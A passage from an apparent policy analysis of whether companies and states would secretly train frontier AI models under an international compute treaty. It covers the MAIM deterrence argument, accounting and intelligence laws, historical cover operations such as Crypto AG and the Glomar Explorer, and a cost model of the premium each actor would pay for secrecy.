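Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But inspectors can no longer check what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. AP's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026) reports that about 200 kilograms of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran says inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The attacks therefore stopped the known work but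 made any hidden work harder to find. A state that lost a data centre to an attack might likewise expel foreign inspectors and scatter its remaining chips.

Exposure does not always lead to an attack, or to a quick one. The United States bombed Iran's Natanz site 23 years after it became public knowledge, and Fordow after 16. Israel bombed Syria's reactor within months of obtaining photographs of it. Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but North Korea has tested six, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites.

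However, even a small chance of war can outweigh everything else. If a war would cost the hypothetical state $1 trillion and one exposure in ten led to war, L would rise by $100 billion and m* would fall from 23 to −7. Leaders may also have personal reasons to fear war more than sanctions, especially after Khamenei's death.

Military force deters states from cheating only if they expect compliance to keep them safe. Bloomberg reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2026 that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability. Other governments may conclude from Iran's case that stopping a programme does not prevent an attack.

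### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development even without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without facing destruction itself. Their argument has six steps:

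1. A state with far more powerful AI than its rivals threatens their survival. It might use the AI against them, or lose control of it.
2. The rivals will therefore try to stop such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can find out about it, for example by hacking the staff's phones or workplace messages.
4. They can disable it. They might start by secretly corrupting the training run, then attack the cooling or power supply with computers, and finally bomb the data centre.
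5. The state cannot protect the project. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.
6. Each government understands all this, so none makes a serious attempt at dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers. They still want governments to maintain it deliberately, by agreeing not to fortify data centres, building them far from cities and explaining in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project.

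The third step is doubtful for a secret project. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could finish a run of 10^26 operations within weeks, which leaves little time to find and sabotage it. A search can take longer than that. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that inspectors still do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran told them about in June 2025.

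Escalation is a problem for the second and fourth steps. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might respond to the bombing of a data centre by attacking something else. A government that fears this may hesitate to bomb, and its rival may count on that. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks, partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault will probably restart the run, and it has no new reason to fear its rival.

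Sabotage alone is also a weak deterrent. If the hypothetical state lost only the run and the model to sabotage, hiding would be worthwhile until the chance of sabotage passed 94%. The state would be risking $1 billion and a lawful alternative worth $2 billion to gain $50 billion.

Governments would also have to agree on when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are hard to define, and propose inspections to distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. A treaty could help by setting a definite limit, such as the 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.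 The two proposals overlap, however, because Article XII of the draft would make sabotage a way of enforcing the limit.

### Exposure of four kinds of state

The table compares what different states would risk by training a model in secret under a treaty. The entries are rough judgements.

| State | Further sanctions | Loss of chips | Open military attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Moderate, mainly from China | Large, if suppliers in Asia took part | Very unlikely |
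| China | Large, but costly to the other side | Moderate, because it already faces restrictions | Very unlikely |
| Trade-dependent middle power | Very large | Almost total | Possible, unless an ally protects it |
| Already sanctioned state | Small | Small | Likelier if it has no nuclear weapons |

The United States is hard to punish financially because much of the world's trade and banking relies on the dollar. China could still restrict materials that American industry needs. When it limited rare earth exports in 2025, a shortage of magnets temporarily shut down a Ford factory in Chicago.

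China has more to lose from sanctions, but Americans bought about $440 billion of its goods in 2024 and would also suffer from a complete break in trade. Even so, losing 1% of its annual output would cost China nearly $200 billion, well above the $107 billion that would deter the hypothetical state. The comparison is imperfect because a superpower might value a secret model at far more than $50 billion.

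Miller's argument best fits the middle power, which would have good reason never to start secret training. If its economy produces $1 trillion a year, a 17% loss, Gharehgozli's estimate for Iran, would be $170 billion. It probably imports all its advanced chips. It would also have no seat on the Executive Council at first, so it could not block an inspection.

An already sanctioned state has much less to lose. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so they can no longer deter Russia by threatening to freeze that money. If further punishment would cost the invented state only $5 billion, its m* would be 30.5, higher than in the original example.

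However, the same sanctions make a large training run harder to carry out. They reduce the money available. *The Effects of International Sanctions on Military Spending of Iran* (2019) estimates that Iran's military spending per person fell by about 54% from its 2012 level. Sanctions also keep out chips. Chervonenkis, a supercomputer that the Russian company Yandex unveiled in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, equal to about 500 H100s. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, it would need 18 to 43 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but it could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in about 10 to 23 weeks. Under a strict treaty, even sanctioned states that pose no threat at today's frontier would therefore be a concern.

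## Companies that train secretly with a state's backing

A government that fears sanctions or attack might let a company train a model for it so that the government can deny taking part. The company might welcome this, because its own government is the authority most likely to punish it. A company that trains in secret may be hiding the work from its government, or its government may know and do nothing, or may have ordered the work and classified it.

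| Barrier | Hiding from its government | Government looks away | Classified orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution at home | Full risk | Low while the policy lasts | Low if the order is lawful and in writing |
| Staff who talk | Whistleblower laws protect many of them | The same | They can go to prison |
| Staff who leave | Remains | Remains | Remains, with lifelong secrecy duties |
| Auditors and investors | Remain | Remain | Partly removed |
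| Money, chips and sites | The company's own | The company's own | The state can supply them |
| Foreign customers and sanctions | Remain | Remain | Remain, and probably grow |

A company hiding its training from its own government faces all the barriers that apply to private firms, but the training may be easy to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* quotes an anonymous former researcher who said that AI companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. The researcher was describing general secretiveness, not an illegal training run.

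When a government chooses not to stop a company's secret training, the company depends on a policy that can change. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would fine app stores up to $5,000 per user if they kept offering TikTok under Chinese ownership. President Trump chose not to enforce it in 2025, and his attorney general sent Apple, Google and others letters assuring them that they had incurred no liability. A freedom-of-information request made the letters public that July. A company training in secret would want a similar letter in case a later government decided to enforce the rules, but the letter would also be evidence against both the company and the government that wrote it.

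The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to stop any illegal training run they discover, so a state that knowingly tolerated one would itself violate the treaty.

### The American accounting exemption

American companies that report to the SEC must keep accurate books and a system of internal accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(3)) can excuse a company from both duties when it cooperates with a federal agency on national security. The text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, sets four conditions:

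- The head of the agency must give the company a specific written directive, under authority from the president.
- The directive must state the facts and circumstances it covers.
- It expires after one year unless the agency renews it in writing.
- The agency must keep a file of its directives and send a summary to the intelligence committees of Congress every October.

President George W. Bush assigned the president's role in this to the director of national intelligence, then John Negroponte, in the White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). When *BusinessWeek* asked whether any president had ever used the power, the White House declined to answer, according to Talking Biz News' *SEC filings may not be as good in disclosure*.

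The exemption lifts only the duties to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls. It does not mention the separate bans on knowingly falsifying those books, misleading auditors or defrauding investors, and it has no effect on AI laws or export controls. Bush's memorandum surprised securities lawyers who spoke to Compliance Week in 2006, but the publication concluded that it would matter little to most businesses and investors.

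An earlier draft of the exemption, *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), would have excused a company only to the extent that accurate books were likely to reveal classified information. Congress left that condition out of the final text. According to the note accompanying the draft, the SEC could still investigate whether a company was using the exemption to hide illegal activity. The note is only weak evidence of how a court would read the law today, because it explains wording that Congress did not adopt.

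The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* bars companies from putting classified information in a prospectus, and a matching rule in the same code covers regular reports and proxy statements. The company must first show the material to the relevant agency, then file the agency's written statement that the missing information is classified or awaiting a classification decision. The SEC therefore learns that the company has left something out, but not what it is.

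A company that trained a model on chips it already rented might not need the accounting exemption, because its books would be correct anyway. The exemption would help more if the state were secretly paying for a new site, since the company would otherwise have to record the money and the hardware.

Classified work can also reduce shareholders' control. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, describes a Pentagon programme for companies that have a classified project and a potentially influential foreign investor or client. About 400 companies had agreed to let government-approved directors, often former spies or military officers, run the business with little or no shareholder oversight. Verstein could not get a list of the companies and found very few details in their public filings. He concludes that the arrangement is often too costly to be worthwhile, partly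 because companies may pass the cost on to the government. If a company had such a board, an investor who suspected a secret training run would have almost no way to investigate it.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) is much broader than the American exemption. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Unlike the American exemption, this duty does not depend on a written directive that expires after a year. China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018) contains the current version, which dates from April 2018 and lets intelligence agencies demand such help.

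People disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law compels companies to do. Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, wrote in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 is often misunderstood and that Western fears of Communist Party influence over Chinese companies are overblown. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replied that the law's power is "insidious and pervasive", and that asking ordinary citizens to defend the country from unspecified threats has a bloody history in China. The NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that Chinese laws may compel even Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work. The centre describes this only as a possibility, and its job is to warn about such risks.

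A third view is that the law changed less than either side suggests. According to an analysis published by Lawfare, the Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law already gave officials similar powers to enter premises, examine records and requisition equipment. The new law also supports intelligence gathering, whereas the Counterespionage Law was more defensive.

This third view seems the most useful for understanding secret training. Training an AI model is not obviously "intelligence work" unless an intelligence agency orders it, so a company might have a legal argument for refusing. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder had criticised them. A company that depends on the state for licences, loans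 and data-centre permits would probably cooperate whatever Article 7 required.

The law has also hurt Chinese companies that never helped an intelligence agency. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that foreign governments and businesses responded to the law by scrutinising all Chinese companies.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. They had many of the machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post* and two European broadcasters published the full story in February 2020, using internal CIA and BND histories.

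A law firm in Liechtenstein concealed who owned Crypto AG's shares, and only a few people at the company knew the owners' identity. Switzerland's neutrality reassured customers. The company also made a profit, so its owners did not have to explain money from outside.

Employees nearly exposed the secret several times. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the Americans became unable to read Syrian messages. He had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. Crypto AG paid $1 million for his release and then dismissed him. Bühler knew nothing about the real owners, but he then told reporters his suspicions. *The Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of the rigged machines in 1995. Several countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but others, including Iran, kept buying.

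The company survived 25 years of well-founded public suspicion because nobody outside it could prove who owned it, even though its customers had the machines in their own offices. People looking for a hidden model would not have that access.

The host government also tolerated the arrangement. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. When the scandal broke, it did the most harm to people who had not taken part. Switzerland suspended the export licence of a company that had bought Crypto AG's international business, which dismissed most of its staff within a year.

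### The Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine sank in the Pacific, in water about five kilometres deep. The CIA decided to raise it and had a huge ship built for the job, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The whole project cost more than $300 million. The cover story was that the ship belonged to the billionaire Howard Hughes, who would use it to mine metals from the seabed. Hughes was a convenient partner because he was reclusive and his holding company had no outside shareholders to ask whether the mining would be profitable.

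The cover story held while the crew worked in plain view of Soviet ships in the summer of 1974. They raised only part of the submarine, because most of it broke off on the way up.

The CIA lost control of the secret after thieves broke into Hughes's offices in Los Angeles in June 1974. The agency feared that they had taken a document about the project, and searching for the document meant telling police officers and FBI agents about the project. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a first, partly inaccurate story in February 1975. William Colby, the director of the CIA, persuaded several editors to hold back further reports, but the columnist Jack Anderson refused and broadcast the story in March. The government then gave up its plan to return for the rest of the submarine.

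A federal agency can guard its own documents with safes, soldiers and secrecy law, but a company may have only an ordinary lock on its office. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, as the CIA did when a journalist requested records about its attempts to suppress the story of the project. Courts have accepted such answers in many later cases, and lawyers still call them "Glomar responses".

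Crypto AG's secret lasted for decades and the *Glomar Explorer*'s for about four years, both far longer than a training run of a few months. But like the lists of nuclear sites, these cases include only arrangements that somebody discovered.

### Classified work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI companies openly do classified work for the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes with uses from logistics to warfighting. The documents include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, though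 the government heavily redacted many of the pages.

According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to use AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Google's agreement reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose" (The Telegraph India, *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*).

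Anthropic was not part of the Pentagon's AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its Claude models had been among the few available on classified systems, mostly through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to a senior official cited in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

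These contracts mainly concern finished models and tools built on them, and they are not evidence that any company has trained a frontier model in secret. A $200 million contract would pay for only a fifth of a $1 billion training run. But the contracts do show that several companies already have staff with security clearances, secure networks and lawyers who know the rules, which a government could build on if it wanted a classified training run.

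### Risks that remain with state backing

Written orders can protect a company at home even after its secret work is exposed. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants, and it soon emerged that telephone companies had helped. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress let courts dismiss them if the attorney general certified, for example, that the government had told the company in writing that the surveillance was lawful. The companies escaped liability only because Congress changed the law afterward.

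Staff can expose a company's secret work even when a state backs it. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave journalists and lawyers documents about a locked room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. He had no security clearance and had worked out the room's purpose from the wiring. Technicians at a data centre could similarly work out that it was being used to train a model and disclose it.

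A state that backs a company can't control whether foreign customers buy from it. In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying, Brazil bought $4.5 billion of Swedish fighter jets instead of Boeing's, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the American bid. Foreign sanctions can cost a company even more. The United States restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, from 2019, partly because it considered Huawei too close to the Chinese state. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, although some of the fall came from selling its budget phone business.

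For the invented company in the earlier example, suppose its government's tolerance lowers the chance of exposure, p, from 50% to 30% and halves the exposure loss, L, to $10 billion. Its break-even premium m* rises from −8 to 1, so it would pay up to twice the open price.

Under classified orders, the state would bear the cost, but the company might not be allowed to sell the model. If it couldn't, the company would want a fee covering both the $2 billion value of its lawful alternative and its expected loss of $3 billion from exposure. On a training run costing $1 billion, that $5 billion fee would add 5 to the secrecy premium, which is measured as a multiple of the run's cost. The hypothetical state could afford this because its limit on the premium, m*, is 23.

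### What each side could reveal

A company and a state that work together in secret face a danger that neither would face alone, because each can expose the other. The company could prove that the state broke a treaty, and the state could prove that the company broke the law or deceived its investors. Exposure would hurt both, so each has a reason to protect the other. This mutual protection can fail if the company goes bankrupt, a new government wants to embarrass the old one, or prosecutors charge an executive who can trade information for a lighter sentence.

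The company and the state are rarely in an equal position. If an official approves the training only informally, the company has no document to show, so the government can deny having approved it and prosecute the company. A company with a written directive has better evidence, but the evidence is classified and its executives could go to prison for publishing it. Classified evidence may not help in court either. Prosecutors accused Joseph Nacchio, the head of the telephone company Qwest, of selling shares when he knew that revenue would disappoint. He answered that he had expected secret government contracts, but the courts excluded the classified evidence, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison in 2007.

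Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court within a year of signing their contract, which shows how quickly such a partnership can break down. Their public dispute was over terms of use that embarrassed neither side. If they had carried out an illegal training run together, the Pentagon would have had more reason to hesitate before cutting the company off, and Anthropic before suing.

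## The premium at which each actor would give up

Comparing actors by their break-even premium, m* = [(1 − p)V − pL − W]/C − 1, requires a value for each variable. Nobody has measured most of these values, so the estimates below are illustrative. They assume that a binding rule forbids a frontier run costing $1 billion, and that an actor who breaks the rule spends the money within a year and needs secrecy for two years.

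### Inputs for five actors

Amounts are in billions of dollars, with a plausible range in brackets. E marks a figure calculated from evidence already described, A marks an assumption, and M marks a mixture of the two. C is 1 (0.3–3) for every actor, the rough estimate for a frontier run in late 2026 (E).

| Actor | V | W | p | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed company | 100 (20–300) A | 20 (5–50) A | 0.40 (0.08–0.66) M | 275 (37–550) M | 2.4 (0.7–12) M |
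| Small private company | 10 (3–50) A | 1 (0–3) A | 0.20 (0.05–0.50) M | 0.5 (0.1–2) A | 1.2 (0.5–5) A |
| State-backed company | 100 (20–300) A | 20 (5–50) A | 0.25 (0.05–0.50) A | 140 (20–275) A | 7.7 (2.4–14.7) M |
| Major power | 500 (50–5,000) A | 50 (−50 to 250) A | 0.33 (0.18–0.70) M | 300 (30–1,200) M | 5.3 (2–12) M |
| Smaller trade-dependent state | 25 (5–100) A | 3 (0–10) A | 0.33 (0.18–0.70) M | 170 (50–340) M | 0.25 (0.25–1) M |

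The large company has finances like Anthropic's because Anthropic has published detailed figures. This choice doesn't imply that Anthropic trains in secret. The company's p is 1 − 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.40, which combines a 33% chance of a leak from 2,000 people over two years with an 11% chance that outsiders notice. Its L is a 25% fall in a market value of $1.1 trillion. Its B is a fifth of the roughly $11.9 billion that Anthropic would spend on research compute in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026. The low end of B, $0.7 billion, applies if the company needs a hidden site, which it would have to disguise in its accounts.

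About 50 people at the small company know about the training run. The probability of detection, p, would be only about 5% if it depended just on leaks and ordinary outsiders. The table uses 20% because the company rents its chips, and a supplier might wonder about a sudden large order. The company has few assets to lose if it is caught.

The state-backed company is the large company with secret approval from its government and permission to sell the model later. Its p is lower and its L is about half as large, much as in the earlier example of a tolerant government. It can also add the state's hideable budget to its own.

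For the major power, B is 5% of the American intelligence budget, and p is based on an average of five years before discovery. L is about $200 billion, or 1% of China's annual output, plus a one-in-ten chance of a war costing $1 trillion. The smaller state produces $1 trillion a year and would lose 17% of its output, the same share Iran lost. Its B is 5% of what Britain spends on its main intelligence agencies, and its V is the same share of output as the major power's.

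### Five estimates

Because C is 1, the budget limit B/C − 1 is B − 1. The premium at which each actor would give up is the smaller of m* and that limit. The last column shows (V − W − C)/(V + L), the probability of exposure that would stop each actor even if secrecy were free.

| Actor | Arithmetic for m* | m* | B − 1 | Giving-up premium | Exposure that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large listed company | 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 275 − 20 − 1 | −71 | 1.4 | None: would not hide | 79/375 = 21% |
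| Small private company | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 0.5 − 1 − 1 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8/10.5 = 76% |
| State-backed company | 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 140 − 20 − 1 | 19 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 79/240 = 33% |
| Major power | 0.67 × 500 − 0.33 × 300 − 50 − 1 | 185 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 449/800 = 56% |
| Smaller state | 0.67 × 25 − 0.33 × 170 − 3 − 1 | −43 | −0.75 | None: would not hide | 21/195 = 11% |

The large company would not hide the run at any premium, because its lawful business is worth much more than the run. That business counts toward L, not W, because it continues whether or not the company cheats, and only exposure endangers it. The expected loss from exposure is $110 billion, against an expected gain of $60 billion. This result depends on p, however. If only 200 people knew about the run, p would be about 8% and m* would be 49, so the company would hide the run if it could afford to.

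The small company would pay a premium of 5.9, but it has to stop at a lower one because it has only $1.2 billion. Safe Superintelligence, a small and secretive AI developer, is roughly this type of company (again, nothing suggests that it breaks any rule). The forecaster FutureSearch bases its estimate of the company's computing capacity largely on a partnership with Nvidia that became public in July 2026. Even a secretive company may have to get its chips through a public deal.

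The small company's budget is less of a barrier to secret training if the compute limit is stricter. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, costs at most $5.6 million when done openly. With $1.2 billion, the company could pay more than 200 times that.

The major power has enough money in total, but the amount it can hide may limit it before chips or retaliation do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the hardware budget of an American national project at around $230 billion a year, enough for about 27 million H100-equivalents in all. The $5.3 billion that could be hidden is about a fortieth of that annual budget.

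A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, a premium of at least 2 to 4, which is just within what the state could hide. At double the price, which some buyers of smuggled chips have paid, it would cost $6 billion to $10 billion and exceed that limit, unless the state could hide as much as $12.3 billion, or 5% of China's official defence budget. A cluster of 500,000 would be too expensive at either price. It would also be well above the 100,000 chips that *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out, so the supply of chips and the money a state could hide limit a cluster to about the same size.

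Retaliation, which comes later, would by itself stop the major power only if L reached about $860 billion or the power valued the model at less than about $224 billion.

The smaller state fails both tests. Keeping the training run secret would cost it far more than it would gain, and it could not hide spending even as large as what the run would cost if done openly.

The state-backed company would give up at a higher premium than the major power only because it can draw on two hidden budgets. A state that wants to hide more spending therefore has a reason to work through a company.

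### Published estimates of the cost of hiding

The premium at which an actor would give up is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what secrecy would cost. The closest published estimate is in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which uses a simulator based on published experiments to estimate the hardware cost of training that stays below proposed registration limits. At 10^25 operations, the hardware costs about three times as much as for an ordinary centralised run, so the secrecy premium is about 2.

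The hardware bill rises steeply with the size of the run:

| Operations | Hardware for an undeclared run | Who could hide the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | All five actors |
| 10^25 | $31 million | All five actors |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | The state-backed company and the major power |

Increasing a secret training run tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, raises its cost more than 120-fold. The simulator predicts that the larger run would still produce a model only about as good as one an ordinary cluster could train with 2.1×10^25 operations. The cost of evasion therefore does much to deter violations of a rule aimed at the largest runs, but almost nothing to protect a strict limit of 10^24.

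These figures leave out staff, electricity and any effort to avoid spies. The simulator also extrapolates its main efficiency estimates from experiments with models 10 to 300 times smaller than those it covers. Rahman considers the broad finding robust but the exact values above 10^26 very uncertain. The same paper finds the extra cost commercially unattractive today but warns that developers might pay it if regulation blocked their other options.

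There is also a little evidence on what premium a state might tolerate for strategic reasons. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, calculates that Chinese companies using Nvidia's older H200 chips could match the best American training clusters at about 50% extra cost. IFP expects the Chinese government to pay at least part of the difference, and assumes subsidies of up to $15 billion. That would be a premium of 0.5 for lawful, open purchases. This suggests that a premium of 0.5 would not deter a major power, but it doesn't show how high the premium would have to be before the power gave up.

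### Changing one input at a time

The next table moves each input from one end of its range to the other, leaves the rest alone, and gives the resulting m*.

| Input changed | Large listed company | Small private company | State-backed company | Major power | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −71 | 5.9 | 19 | 185 | −43 |
| V | −119 to 49 | 0.3 to 38 | −41 to 169 | −117 to 3,200 | −57 to 7 |
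| W | −101 to −56 | 3.9 to 6.9 | −11 to 34 | −15 to 285 | −50 to −40 |
| p | −169 to 49 | 2.8 to 7.5 | −41 to 67 | −111 to 305 | −116 to −14 |
| L | −181 to 24 | 5.6 to 6.0 | −15 to 49 | −112 to 274 | −99 to −4 |

V has the largest effect on the small company, the state-backed company and the major power. For the large company, p matters most, followed closely by L. A change in V, p or L alone could lead the large company to hide the run, so the central estimate that it would not do so is less secure than it appears from an m* of −71.

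The small company's m* never falls below 0.3, which is above its budget limit of 0.2, so the premium at which it would give up depends only on B and C. That premium would be 4 if the company had $5 billion to spend. With $0.5 billion, it could not afford the run at all.

B and C also determine the premium at which the major power and the state-backed company would give up, as long as hiding is worthwhile for them. Across the range of B, that premium runs from 1 to 11 for the major power and from 1.4 to 13.7 for the state-backed company. If the run cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the premiums would fall to about 0.8 and 1.6, respectively. Rising frontier training costs therefore make hiding harder, unless hideable budgets grow as fast.

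The smaller state is the most predictable of the five actors. The premium at which it would give up, m*, is positive only if V is very high, and even then the budget it could hide would be too small to train a frontier model.

### Spending more to lower the risk

So far p has been fixed, but an actor can spend extra money, s, to lower it. Its expected gain is then

(1 − p(s))V − p(s)L − C − s

Each percentage point taken off p therefore saves 1% of V + L. Another dollar spent on secrecy is worthwhile only while it reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar:

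−(dp/ds)(V + L) > 1

One percentage point is worth $8 billion to the major power, $3.75 billion to the large company, $2.4 billion to the state-backed company, about $2 billion to the smaller state, and $0.1 billion to the small company.

Suppose, using an invented rate, that each extra $1 billion removes a third of the remaining exposure probability, p. For the major power, the first billion cuts p from 33% to 22% and saves an expected $88 billion. It would want to spend about $11.5 billion extra, but can hide only $4.3 billion beyond the cost of the run. Spending that $4.3 billion would bring p down to about 6%.

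For the small company, the first $1 billion spent on secrecy would cut p by 6.7 points and save only $0.7 billion, so extra secrecy is not worth buying. The company would pay a premium only if the run could not go ahead without one.

The large company has $1.4 billion to spend on secrecy, which would lower p from 40% to 23%. Hiding would still lose it about $7 billion on average, but it would break even if it had $1.6 billion to spend, only about $200 million more. An actor that obeys the law when p is fixed may break it once it can buy a lower p.

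Real secrecy spending probably has weaker returns than this. Guards, extra sites and cover stories all need people, and those people can talk.

### Strict bans, cheating rivals and first-mover advantages

A strict ban takes away lawful alternatives as well as the forbidden run. If the major power could do nothing useful within the rules, W would fall from $50 billion to zero, and the exposure probability needed to deter it would rise from 56% to 62%. If its leaders also believed that a rival was cheating and that obeying would cost them $50 billion, W would be −$50 billion and the required probability would be 69%.

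The same fear can raise V, since a model is worth more to a state if it protects against a rival's model. A belief that whoever succeeds first will keep the advantage can also raise V. With V at $1 trillion and W at −50, the major power would give up only if the probability of exposure were above 81%.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat this first-mover gain as central to whether an agreement is stable. They ask which kind of agreement would give the smallest advantage to the first country to break it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that neither side has a reason to break an agreement if the other would see it and do the same. In the formula, an immediate matching response would reduce V. The argument is weaker for secret training, because the other side can respond only after discovering it.

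Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the closest published model of the willingness to cheat. Two rival countries agree to pause frontier AI, and either may secretly carry on. With illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 = 2.5

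which gives p = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

This is well below the major power's 56%, mainly because complying in Gan's model is worth 78% as much as successful cheating, compared with 10% for the major power here. If W were 78% of V, or $390 billion, an exposure probability of 14% would be enough to stop the major power.

With a 32% chance of detection, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence works in the model because cheating is a bad gamble, but a reckless or overconfident leader might still try it. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

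In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. A project needs 12 months if it starts when the pause does, 8.6 if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts two years later. Inspectors therefore have less time to find later projects, and monitoring becomes more expensive. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the two countries gain from cooperating.

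The agreement lasts longer when W, the payoff from complying, is higher. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, complying becomes safer, which raises its payoff from 2.5 to 2.6 and allows the agreement to last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. These durations depend on chosen inputs, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the direction of the effects is more believable than the exact number of months. A treaty will be easier to enforce if it leaves its members with benefits they value as well as restrictions.

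### When V has no price

This assumes that leaders can put a dollar value on V. That is hard for those who expect advanced AI to bring lasting power over every rival, and for those who expect it to kill everyone.

As V grows, the exposure probability needed to stop an actor approaches 100%. At a V of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, the major power would hide the run unless the probability of exposure were about 99%, which almost no policy could achieve.

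Fear of catastrophe pushes the other way. Suppose success brings a gain G but also a probability q of a disaster costing K. Then

V = (1 − q)G − qK

With G at $500 billion and K at $20 trillion, about a year of China's output, V is zero when q is 500/20,500, or 2.4%. Two leaders who put the risk at 1% and 5% would therefore disagree about whether the model was worth having. Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat of retaliation. In a version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the rival would at first rather wait than restart the race, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart it.

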